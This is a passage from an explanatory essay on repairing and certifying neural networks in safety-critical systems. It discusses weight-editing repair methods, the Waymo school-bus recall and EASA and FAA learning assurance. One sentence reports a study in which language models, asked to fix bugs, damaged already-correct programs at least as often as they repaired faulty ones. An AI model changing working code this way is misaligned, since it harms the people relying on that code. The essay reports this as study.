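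Methods that fixed more errors also tended to introduce more. Editable Training fixed 36.5% of a network's errors but introduced new errors on 12.4% of all test images. Because the network had originally been wrong on about a third of the images, that was roughly one new error for every error fixed. A method that made very small changes introduced almost no new errors but also fixed almost none.

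Large networks were harder to fix. A method called Apricot corrected over 70% of the errors in a small network that reads handwritten digits, but only 2.6% of those in a larger network that recognises objects. It reduced the largest network's accuracy by more than 10%. Detecting pedestrians is harder than reading digits, so the results for the larger networks are probably a better guide to how well a pedestrian detector could be fixed.

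Some repair methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In the toy detector, finding the man requires 0.5 − 0.6w to be above zero, so w must be below 0.833. Ignoring the shadow requires 0.4 − 0.5w to be below zero, so w must be above 0.8. Setting w to 0.82 provably meets both conditions, so no test is needed to confirm it.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) does the same for all the weights in one layer of a network. Developers list the inputs the network must get right, and the method turns them into linear conditions on the weights. A standard solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies every condition, or shows that no change to that layer can satisfy them all. The conditions stay linear because the repaired network uses its original weights to determine which neurons are active and the new weights to calculate their values.

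This guarantee covers only the listed inputs. A woman with the same edges as the man but a darkness of 0.65 would get a score of 0.5 − 0.82 × 0.65 = −0.033, so the repaired toy detector would miss her. The developers wanted a detector that finds people in dark coats, but they have proved only that this one finds one man in one image.

Proofs for whole ranges of inputs exist for much smaller networks. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) shows how to prove that an edit removes a behaviour throughout one region of inputs and preserves another behaviour elsewhere. This is very close to what the radar engineer could show, but the method applies to networks with a single hidden layer, and its proofs assume exact arithmetic.

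Other recent work is on repairing controllers, which choose a movement from a few measurements such as position and speed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a controller only in the region around a new obstacle, and tests this on four small problems, including controlling a pendulum. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a two-dimensional docking manoeuvre. Like ACAS Xu, and unlike a pedestrian detector, these controllers have a few inputs with plain meanings.

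### Adding a rule around the model

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and write a rule that corrects the model's output. For example, they could make the car slow down whenever the radar picks up an object moving at walking pace near the road, even if the detector hasn't found a pedestrian. This would protect many wheelchair users, and engineers could assure the rule the same way as the speed limiter.

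The main advantage is that the change is local. When the rule's condition is false, the software behaves exactly as before, so negative flips cannot occur. Apart from the proofs for very small networks, none of the methods that alter weights can guarantee this.

The rule works only if ordinary code can recognise when to apply it. The radar rule wouldn't help a wheelchair user waiting in the road, and it would slow the car for a dog. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold is an even simpler change, but it affects every image and produces more false alarms.

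Rules also accumulate, and after a few years a car might have dozens, each written for a weakness in a model the company has since replaced. Some would be unnecessary and others might conflict. Sculley and colleagues describe a related problem, in which developers build a second model to correct the errors of the first. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the second still corrects for the old errors.

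Developers can also keep the old model and use it where the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old language model. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because going back to the old model also discards correct answers from the new one. You et al. had more success combining the old and repaired versions of a face classifier, which reduced regressions while keeping accuracy fairly high. In a car, both models would have to run on every image within the same tenth of a second.

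### Conventional fixes that go wrong

The radar repair was an ideal case, but programmers often fix the wrong thing, or only part of it. Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes made after release to three open-source operating systems and a commercial one (*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, 2011). At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which, like the radar fault, depend on the timing of different tasks, the figure was 39%. Programmers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

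One Linux repair shows how a fix can look right and still fail. The file-system code read a number called `count` from a disk, and a very large value could cause an overflow. A programmer added a check that rejected any value above a maximum. But the code stored `count` as a type that can be negative, so some very large values became negative and passed the check. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that the complete fix, made 18 days later, changed `count` to a type that can't be negative.

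Qi and colleagues examined 25,113 security flaws with published open-source patches. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch. An earlier patch had been incomplete in 641 cases and had introduced a new bug in 119, with some overlap. Together, these cases make up about 3% of all the flaws, far below Yin and colleagues' figures, but this share counts only faulty patches that someone noticed and recorded in the vulnerability database.

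Bad fixes can also remain hidden for a long time. For *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 incomplete fixes from the Linux kernel. In one, a programmer typed the wrong variable name, and nobody corrected it for 1,564 days. In others, the programmer fixed a fault in one module but overlooked the same fault in a similar one. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains in which the fix for one regression causes another.

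Even ordinary code can have surprising side effects of the kind Sculley and colleagues described. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, counted 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser, including both new features and fixes, and found that 11,910 (12.2%) had introduced new bugs. When programmers restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page, for example, the search box began to shift whenever a search found nothing.

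Handing bug fixing to AI doesn't necessarily help. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had language models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in short competition programs, some of which were already correct. The models damaged correct programs at least as much as they improved faulty ones.

Most of these figures come from browsers and operating systems, whose developers don't have to follow DO-178C or ISO 26262. Trace links, impact analysis and independent review should catch some of the same mistakes in a brake controller, but it is hard to say how many without comparable figures for safety-critical software.

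The rates also measure something different from negative flips. One Firefox bug can affect everyone who uses a feature, while a negative flip is a wrong answer on one test image. Still, about seven in eight Firefox changes caused no known bug, whereas every model update that Yan and colleagues compared made some correct answers wrong. When a conventional fix fails, an engineer can usually find out why. Anyone who knows the programming language can see the mistake in the Linux repair by reading two lines, but reading a detector's weights in the same way would not explain why it stopped detecting a particular child after retraining.

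## A fix examined: Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's attempt to make its robotaxis stay stopped for school buses is an unusually well documented fix to a product that combines both kinds of software. The legal rule is short. In Texas, where most of the publicly reported incidents happened, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (a small stop sign that swings out from the bus's side). They may not move again until the bus drives on, according to dpa-AFX's *NTSB Probes Waymo Robotaxis After Reports Of Illegally Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). A programmer could write most of this in one line:

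`if (bus_stopped && bus_signals_active) remain_stopped();`

Three tests would be enough for full MC/DC.

### The August release

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what went wrong. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. An older feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

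This was a regression, but part of the fault was probably older than the release. The feature for priority vehicles apparently had no effective exception for a school bus with its signals on, which did no harm until the new predictions began to trigger the feature. Predicting traffic better and keeping out of the way of buses are both sensible aims, so a reviewer who looked at either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

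The first event that Waymo links to the defect happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All the cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as two million miles a week, so the cars drove about 16 million miles in that time.

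Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

### Violations after the update

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could count violations itself. By 20 November it had found 19 that school year, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

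Five of the 19 incidents happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates weren't working. But Waymo was still installing them until 17 November, so some of those five cars may have been running the old software.

An incident on 1 December is harder to explain away. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025) quotes the district's police chief as saying that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed it, and that students were boarding. By the district's count, this was the 20th citation of the school year. In the recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, so at least eight of the 20 were outside its explanation.

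The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo could have implemented this restriction with only a clock, but it would have lost about eight hours of service a day. In 2026 the company did accept restrictions on freeways and flood-prone roads while it worked on problems there.

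In early December the district offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and that Waymo brought two cars and worked with the buses for four hours. Waymo said in a statement that the purpose was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* criticises that statement as an attempt to excuse avoidable danger. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations after the tests.

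By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update, and the district said the fix had failed. The five violations added since 20 November are too few to show which was right. Allowing for holidays, there were about five school weeks in that period, so the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about 7.5 violations. If violations occur at random, there is about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer without any improvement.

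Pickford, a school police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket doesn't change a car's software, whether that is a frozen model or hand-written code. Waymo has to release new software, which can correct the behaviour in every car at once or, as happened in August, introduce a new mistake in all of them.

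### The remote agent's answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based on video, of an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin. At about 7:55 on 12 January 2026, a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

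Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent a question to a remote agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it. There were no collisions.

Even a perfect fix for the August defect would not have prevented this. The car had stopped correctly, and it moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer, not to clear the way for a bus.

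Remote agents are a routine part of Waymo's system. In a filing with California's utilities regulator about traffic lights that have lost power, Waymo explains that a car may ask an agent to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the reply. For school buses, a designer could require more than one confirmation before the car moves, much like braking if either of two detectors registers a pedestrian. The car would sometimes wait behind a parked bus unnecessarily, but that is usually much less harmful than passing a bus that is loading children.

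School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the NTSB's findings. The NTSB, which opened investigation HWY26FH007 on 23 January, has described the agent's error but has not yet determined the probable cause. It also has to explain the other Austin incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

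### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing the update, so the regulator wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

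Opening a query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. At most ten of Austin's first 24 violations came after 17 November, so the majority that NHTSA reported must include later incidents, incidents in other cities or events that the district didn't count.

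The rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them happened after the remedy. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 12 in the following 30, most would have happened after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost two thirds.

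Waymo's reply is stronger evidence of improvement than its statements in the winter. There were about 19 school weeks between the start of April and the opening of the query. If there were no citations in that time, the zero-failure formula would put the underlying rate below about one every six weeks, with 95% confidence, compared with 1.5 a week in Austin the previous autumn. This assumes that Waymo's statement is complete, that its cars still drove at school times and that the district issued citations as before. Citations also miss some events, as on 22 September. If the improvement came in spring, the November update can't fully explain it.

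### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers pass stopped school buses far more often in total than Waymo cars do. The Austin district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it began issuing camera citations in 2024, and now records a little over 7,000. Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January was Waymo's.

Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than people do. This may be true, but checking it would require dividing each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Waymo has said only that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country. NHTSA asked for the number of stopped buses each vehicle had encountered in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

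The evidence on crashes is much better. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about three, where human drivers would have had about 58). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Austin was the one city where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

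These are large differences, and a city that banned Waymo's cars because of the school-bus incidents might well have more injuries on its roads. But the comparison combines many software versions and all kinds of driving, so it can't show whether one release handles school buses correctly. It also wouldn't include the reported bus incidents, because none of them involved a collision. By the zero-failure formula, 24 passes without a collision only rule out a risk above about 12% per pass. The true risk is probably far lower, but 24 passes are too few to show that.

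Waymo notes in the recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That adds a second layer of protection, but a limited one. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, apparently with no school bus involved. The child had minor injuries, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The school-bus law instead makes drivers stop before any child appears, so it protects children even when they step out too close for anyone to brake in time.

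### Where the fault was

The explanations so far point to different parts of the system:

| Incidents | Explanation | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | The car approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible | Perception |
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | The software gave priority to not blocking other vehicles | Prediction and planning |
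| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote agent wrongly answered that the signals were not active | Human procedure |

ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* gives the first explanation, in a statement from Waymo. In Atlanta, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side. It passed students getting off and an arm that extends from the front of the bus to keep children in the driver's view. A human driver who couldn't see the lights could still have guessed from the students and the arm that the bus was unloading.

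So the hard part of the rule is `bus_signals_active`. As with legs and heads in a rule for pedestrians, the software must rely on what its sensors detect, perhaps in low sun or with a lorry blocking the view. Developers would have to specify how sure the car must be before it treats the signals as off, and what it should do while it is unsure. Waymo's interest in light patterns in December suggests its engineers were working on this too.

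The second difficulty was the order of priority between two requirements, which engineers can specify completely. If the software never moves the car for another vehicle while `bus_signals_active` is true, a reviewer can confirm from the code that the August behaviour can't recur in that situation. But when perception wrongly sets the variable to false, the same code lets the car go. The remote agent's answer on 12 January may also have let the car go, whatever the software had calculated before.

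Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, they would need another explanation too.

### Code or weights

Waymo's recall report does not state whether engineers edited code, retrained a network or both, and Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. The August release included "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". Developers often use neural networks for such predictions, so new weights are plausible, but a new method could equally mean new code around an old network. The remedy sounds more like a written rule, since Waymo says the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. But engineers could also get that result by training the part of the system that chooses the car's movements.

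NHTSA asked for a detailed description of every relevant design change since March 2020, and it defined the system to include data as well as software and hardware. A full answer should therefore reveal any retraining, but the public may not get to read it. In the separate Santa Monica investigation, the public copy of Waymo's reply contains the regulator's questions, with blank spaces for the answers.

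The case therefore doesn't show that retraining failed, or that a written rule would have worked better, because the November remedy may have been a written rule. It does show that a successful test of one repair proves little when several faults can produce the same illegal manoeuvre. Waymo reported that it had validated the November update before installing it. Even if that validation correctly showed that the August defect was fixed, a car could still pass a stopped bus two weeks later for a different reason.

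## What aviation authorities now accept

An aircraft manufacturer can't install a trained network until an authority such as EASA or the FAA accepts the evidence that it is safe, whereas Waymo tested its school-bus update itself and then installed it. Neither authority has finished its rules for this evidence. EASA started with general guidance for all learned components, while the FAA started with individual products and plans to generalise from them.

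For now, both authorities are concentrating on frozen models. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A developer may retrain a learned model on data from real flights, but each new version needs its own assurance. The FAA expected that developing methods for assuring learning AI would take more than three years of further research.

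### Learning assurance

According to the FAA, training leaves a gap in the chain of requirements, because the most detailed requirements are in effect the network's weights. Existing standards still work for the aircraft and its systems, above the gap, and for the software that runs the weights, below it.

EASA's method for filling the gap is learning assurance, which it defined in a March 2024 concept paper as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on data it has never processed (generalisation) and cope with adverse conditions (robustness). Conventional assurance has much the same purpose, but developers look for errors in requirements and code instead of in data and training.

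The V-model becomes a W, made up of two Vs in sequence. The first goes from the component's requirements down to the data and training, then up through tests of the trained model. The second goes from the trained model down to software on the aircraft's computer, then up through tests of the complete system.

| Step in the W | Conventional counterpart | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the component | Software requirements | Developers also write requirements for the data |
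| Data management | Detailed requirements for programmers | Examples take their place |
| Training | Writing code | A program sets the weights |
| Verification of the trained model | Code reviews, tests and structural coverage | Tests remain, but statistics and coverage of the operating conditions replace the rest |
| Implementation | Software development under DO-178C | Developers must also show that the model's behaviour survived the conversion |
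| Integration | Integration and system tests | Very little |

### The steps of the W

Pai's system, for example, warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. One requirement for its network might be to miss the sign in at most 10% of images taken within 85 m of it. The developers also have to define the network's operating conditions in more detail than those of the whole system. The system's conditions might include rain, while the network's also include how much the camera's vibration blurs the image. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA uses "operational design domain" only for the conditions of a component, such as this network, whereas carmakers use it for those of the whole system.

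The next step is to set requirements for the data, such as where the images come from, how accurate the labels are and how fully the images cover the operating conditions. The developers collect and label images to meet these requirements, then divide them into three sets. They train on the first, use the second to compare candidate models, and keep the third for the final test.

EASA suggests checking for gaps by dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. Five bands of distance, four kinds of light and four kinds of weather make 80 boxes. If the box for distant signs in fog at dusk is empty, the developers know what to collect. This check could have revealed that SMIRK's training data had no stationary pedestrians, but only if walking speed had been one of the dimensions. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

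The developers record the network's design, the loss function, the training settings and how they chose the starting weights. They must also give evidence that training is repeatable and stable, so that a different random start or a few changed images wouldn't produce a much worse network. Developers of conventional software don't have to show that a second team of programmers would have written an equally good program.

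The team then verifies the trained model on the test images. If the model fails and the team corrects the data or the settings, it may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. EASA also expects the tests to cover every pair of operating conditions. This pairwise testing is the closest equivalent in the W to structural coverage, but it leaves out most combinations of three conditions.

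The hardest objective is probably the generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on the gap between the error rate during development and the error rate in service. One formula in the concept paper limits the gap to

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong and d measures how flexible the model is. For a large network, d is typically at least as big as the number of weights. For SMIRK's detector, with d = 7.5 million and a billion training images, the formula gives about 0.20, so the error rate in service could still be 20 percentage points higher than in training.

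EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and accepts bounds calculated from a separate test set instead. For Pai's sign detector, 26,393 independent test images were enough to bound the gap at 1.2 points, regardless of how many weights the network had.

In the second V, software engineers implement the trained model under DO-178C. They must also show that converting it for the aircraft's computer preserved its behaviour within a stated tolerance, as Valot and colleagues did for their aircraft-weight network. Existing guidance for that computer's hardware covers custom chips and multicore processors, but EASA says graphics processors need their own guidance. Finally, the team tests the component on the aircraft's computer, connected to its sensors, and archives the datasets and data-processing tools as carefully as it would source code.

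The concept paper also indicates which steps a developer must repeat after a change. Moving an approved function to another airport requires collecting new data and verifying the model again, while moving it to a new computer mostly affects the implementation steps. This impact analysis is useful but much coarser than the radar engineer's search for affected functions.

EASA sets objectives and leaves the methods largely to the developer. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, worked out a method for seven of the objectives, mainly about defining the system and its operating conditions. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system and acknowledge that a complete safety case would need much more.

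### Europe's proposals

EASA can apply the concept paper to a particular project through special conditions, but the paper isn't law, and binding rules have to go through public consultation. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which would turn the paper's approach into detailed specifications. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

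The proposal covers what EASA calls Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which can act on their own while a person oversees them. These levels measure autonomy and are separate from the design assurance levels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and write the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

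Progress has been slow. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the consultation closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or its second proposal. Neither appears to have been published since.

In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. As of December 2026, applicants have extensive guidance but no final European rule to comply with.

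### The draft standard

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, that both authorities could recognise as they do DO-178C. The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to frozen models trained on labelled examples, and to uses no more critical than level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

Publication of the standard is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In late October, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The document of worked use cases had slipped to mid-2027, so developers may have to apply the standard for some months without it. The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally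 non-deterministic qualities", which is odd because the group's draft covers only frozen models.

Finishing the document won't guarantee that the authorities adopt it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants it in time for its own rulemaking. EASA also insists that it apply to air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover the learned component from end to end, and reflect experience from real projects. The FAA objects more fundamentally that the draft concentrates on how developers make a model instead of on the model they deploy.

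### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA relies on issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree on how to handle something that existing guidance doesn't cover. The best-documented example for machine learning is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. The usual algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function is at level D because the pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion.

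Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the evidence that the company offered:

| Evidence | Contents |
|---|---|
| Design and intended use | The network's structure and the conditions in which it should work |
| Data and training | The datasets, how Collins collected and prepared them, the training tools and the settings |
| Performance | Test results showing that the trained model meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability |

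The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

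Collins deliberately chose an easy case. Like the earlier network that imitated the braking rule, this one replaces a known calculation, so the original algorithm can supply the right answers. EASA usually prefers real data, but it allows all the test data for such networks to come from an accurate model.

The FAA's roadmap lists three typical uses of machine learning in aviation: solving equations quickly, recognising features in an image and perceiving the surroundings. The Collins network is an example of the first, so it is a good precedent for other networks that replace a calculation. It is a much weaker precedent for networks that detect signs or other aircraft in camera images.

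An issue paper is also only an agreement on how to show compliance, and the equipment must still be approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project demonstrated that existing processes can certify novel machine-learning algorithms. That conclusion goes somewhat further than an agreed method can support.

Approvals since then are hard to confirm. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a traffic-detection system that EASA might certify early in 2026. No public confirmation of either had been found by early December, although EASA may have granted an approval with little publicity. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to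 certify such systems with confidence, but its research ended in September 2024.

### Six measurements of a finished model

The FAA has described six characteristics instead of a development process. It expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements and then demonstrate them on the deployed system. The table applies them to a cruise-level adviser. The meanings come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, but the example requirements and their numbers are invented.

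| Characteristic | Meaning | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the development data | Within 200 feet of the original algorithm on average |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating conditions | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | The error when the model makes predictions | Within 300 feet on average for new flights |
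| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of recommendations are wrong by over 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | At most 100 feet for a 1% change in weight |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs | Examples for every combination of weight and temperature bands |

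An assessor can check most of these without knowing how Collins or anyone else trained the network. Checking the fourth would take about 3,000 independent flights without a large error, according to the zero-failure formula. If the network imitates an algorithm, a computer could simulate these flights very quickly.

### The finished model or the process

The best argument for the FAA's position is that passengers fly with one particular model, and a well-run development process gives little evidence of which mistakes that model makes. Learned components also lack the long service record that supports process evidence for hand-written software. The FAA also points out that a trained model is a mathematical function, which engineers already know how to measure.

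Industry has its own reasons to agree. Ford of Collins told Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety." On this view, it shouldn't matter to a pilot whether an altitude reading comes from a neural network or conventional code.

EASA replies that measurements cover only the inputs someone thought to try. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Suppose a team photographs No Entry signs only at airports with fresh paint, then splits the photographs into training and test sets. The network may do very well on the test and still miss faded signs. An assessor might notice this problem from the records of where the photographs came from, but not from the test score.

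A test score also depends on how the developers used the test. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that aren't good enough, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team could submit that one with a genuine test report, and a reviewer could learn about the other 19 only from the development records. This is why EASA asks for an independent test set and may require a new one after a failure.

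EASA's and the FAA's positions are closer than they seem. Both authorities want evidence about how a model was developed and about the finished model, but they differ over which should count for more. The last of the FAA's six characteristics concerns the data, and the Collins evidence included a full account of the training. EASA also requires developers to test the finished model on the aircraft's computer. Measurements of the finished model should come first, because a good process can still produce a bad network, but an assessor needs the process records to know how far to trust the measurements.

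Because of this difference, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may still have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the added cost could make some safety features uneconomic. AIA, the US aerospace industry's association, wants regulators to focus on the end safety goals and accept one another's findings.

### The ceiling at level C

EASA and the drafting committee both cap supervised learning at level C. EASA caps unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, at level D. EASA's reasons are that there is little experience of such systems in service and that nobody has yet established acceptable ways to meet some of the harder objectives for the most critical uses. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee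 has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The amount of testing required supports a line at about this point. Aviation guidance usually allows a major failure (level C) about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one (level B) about once in 10 million. Under the zero-failure formula, demonstrating these rates takes 300,000 and 30 million flight hours without a failure. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need one year to demonstrate the level C rate and a hundred years to demonstrate the level B rate.

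Levels C and D also depend less than level A on techniques that fail for neural networks, such as structural coverage. DO-178C requires only statement coverage at level C and no structural coverage at level D.

However, the ceiling doesn't depend on how well developers can check a particular network. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have a complete specification and some proven properties. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which combines such networks with other means of keeping the compressed tables correct. If a safety assessment put a system like this at level B, its developers couldn't use the draft standard, however complete their checks. Developers of a sign detector at level C could use it, although nobody can fully specify what a sign looks like in pixels.

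The same ceiling also permits more on some aircraft than on others. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. A network could then fly a small drone, but could only advise the pilots of an airliner. This makes sense if the drone endangers few people, and it would give the authorities experience with networks that do more than recommend an altitude.

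Designers may also be able to stay below the ceiling by putting a conventional guard around the network. If the guard prevents harm regardless of what the network outputs, the safety assessment may assign the network a lower level than the function as a whole. EASA doesn't let developers lower the level of parts inside the learned component's own unit, so the guard would apparently have to be outside that unit. The ceiling remains a barrier for functions that no simple guard can check, such as perception.

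EASA says it will revisit its limits as experience grows. In 2024 the FAA thought the authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, given focused research. The committee's plans for a second issue of its standard mention more learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but not a higher level.

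## Approving cars and medical devices that change after approval

Aviation authorities can insist on frozen models partly because the functions they have considered so far change slowly. The best cruising altitude depends on an aircraft's weight and the surrounding air in the same way every year, so one approved network can stay in service for a long time. City streets and hospitals change faster, so companies that make self-driving cars or medical software want to retrain their models after approval, but an approval covers one version of a product.

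Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* why some models go out of date. A model that has learned a fixed relationship can remain useful on data unlike its training data. If the relationship changes, the model is reliable only while conditions stay as they were in training. Suppose a car has learned from street scenes that people standing upright move at walking or running pace. This was a good rule until people began riding electric scooters at 25 km/h. An authority could have been right to approve that car in 2016, and it could have been unsafe two years later without any change to its software.

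### Is every retrained model a new product?

On a strict view, a retrained model is a new product and needs a full reassessment. The original approval is based on tests of one set of weights. Retraining can change every weight and cause the model to fail on cases it previously got right, so the maker can't assume that any of the old test results still hold.

Retraining a model invalidates its earlier test results, but much of the other evidence for a product doesn't depend on the model's weights. If a carmaker retrains only its pedestrian detector, the hazard analysis, the requirements and the test scenarios may all remain valid. The assurance of the brakes and of any speed limiter written in conventional code may also remain valid. The team has to repeat every test that involves the detector, which is a lot of work but less than starting again.

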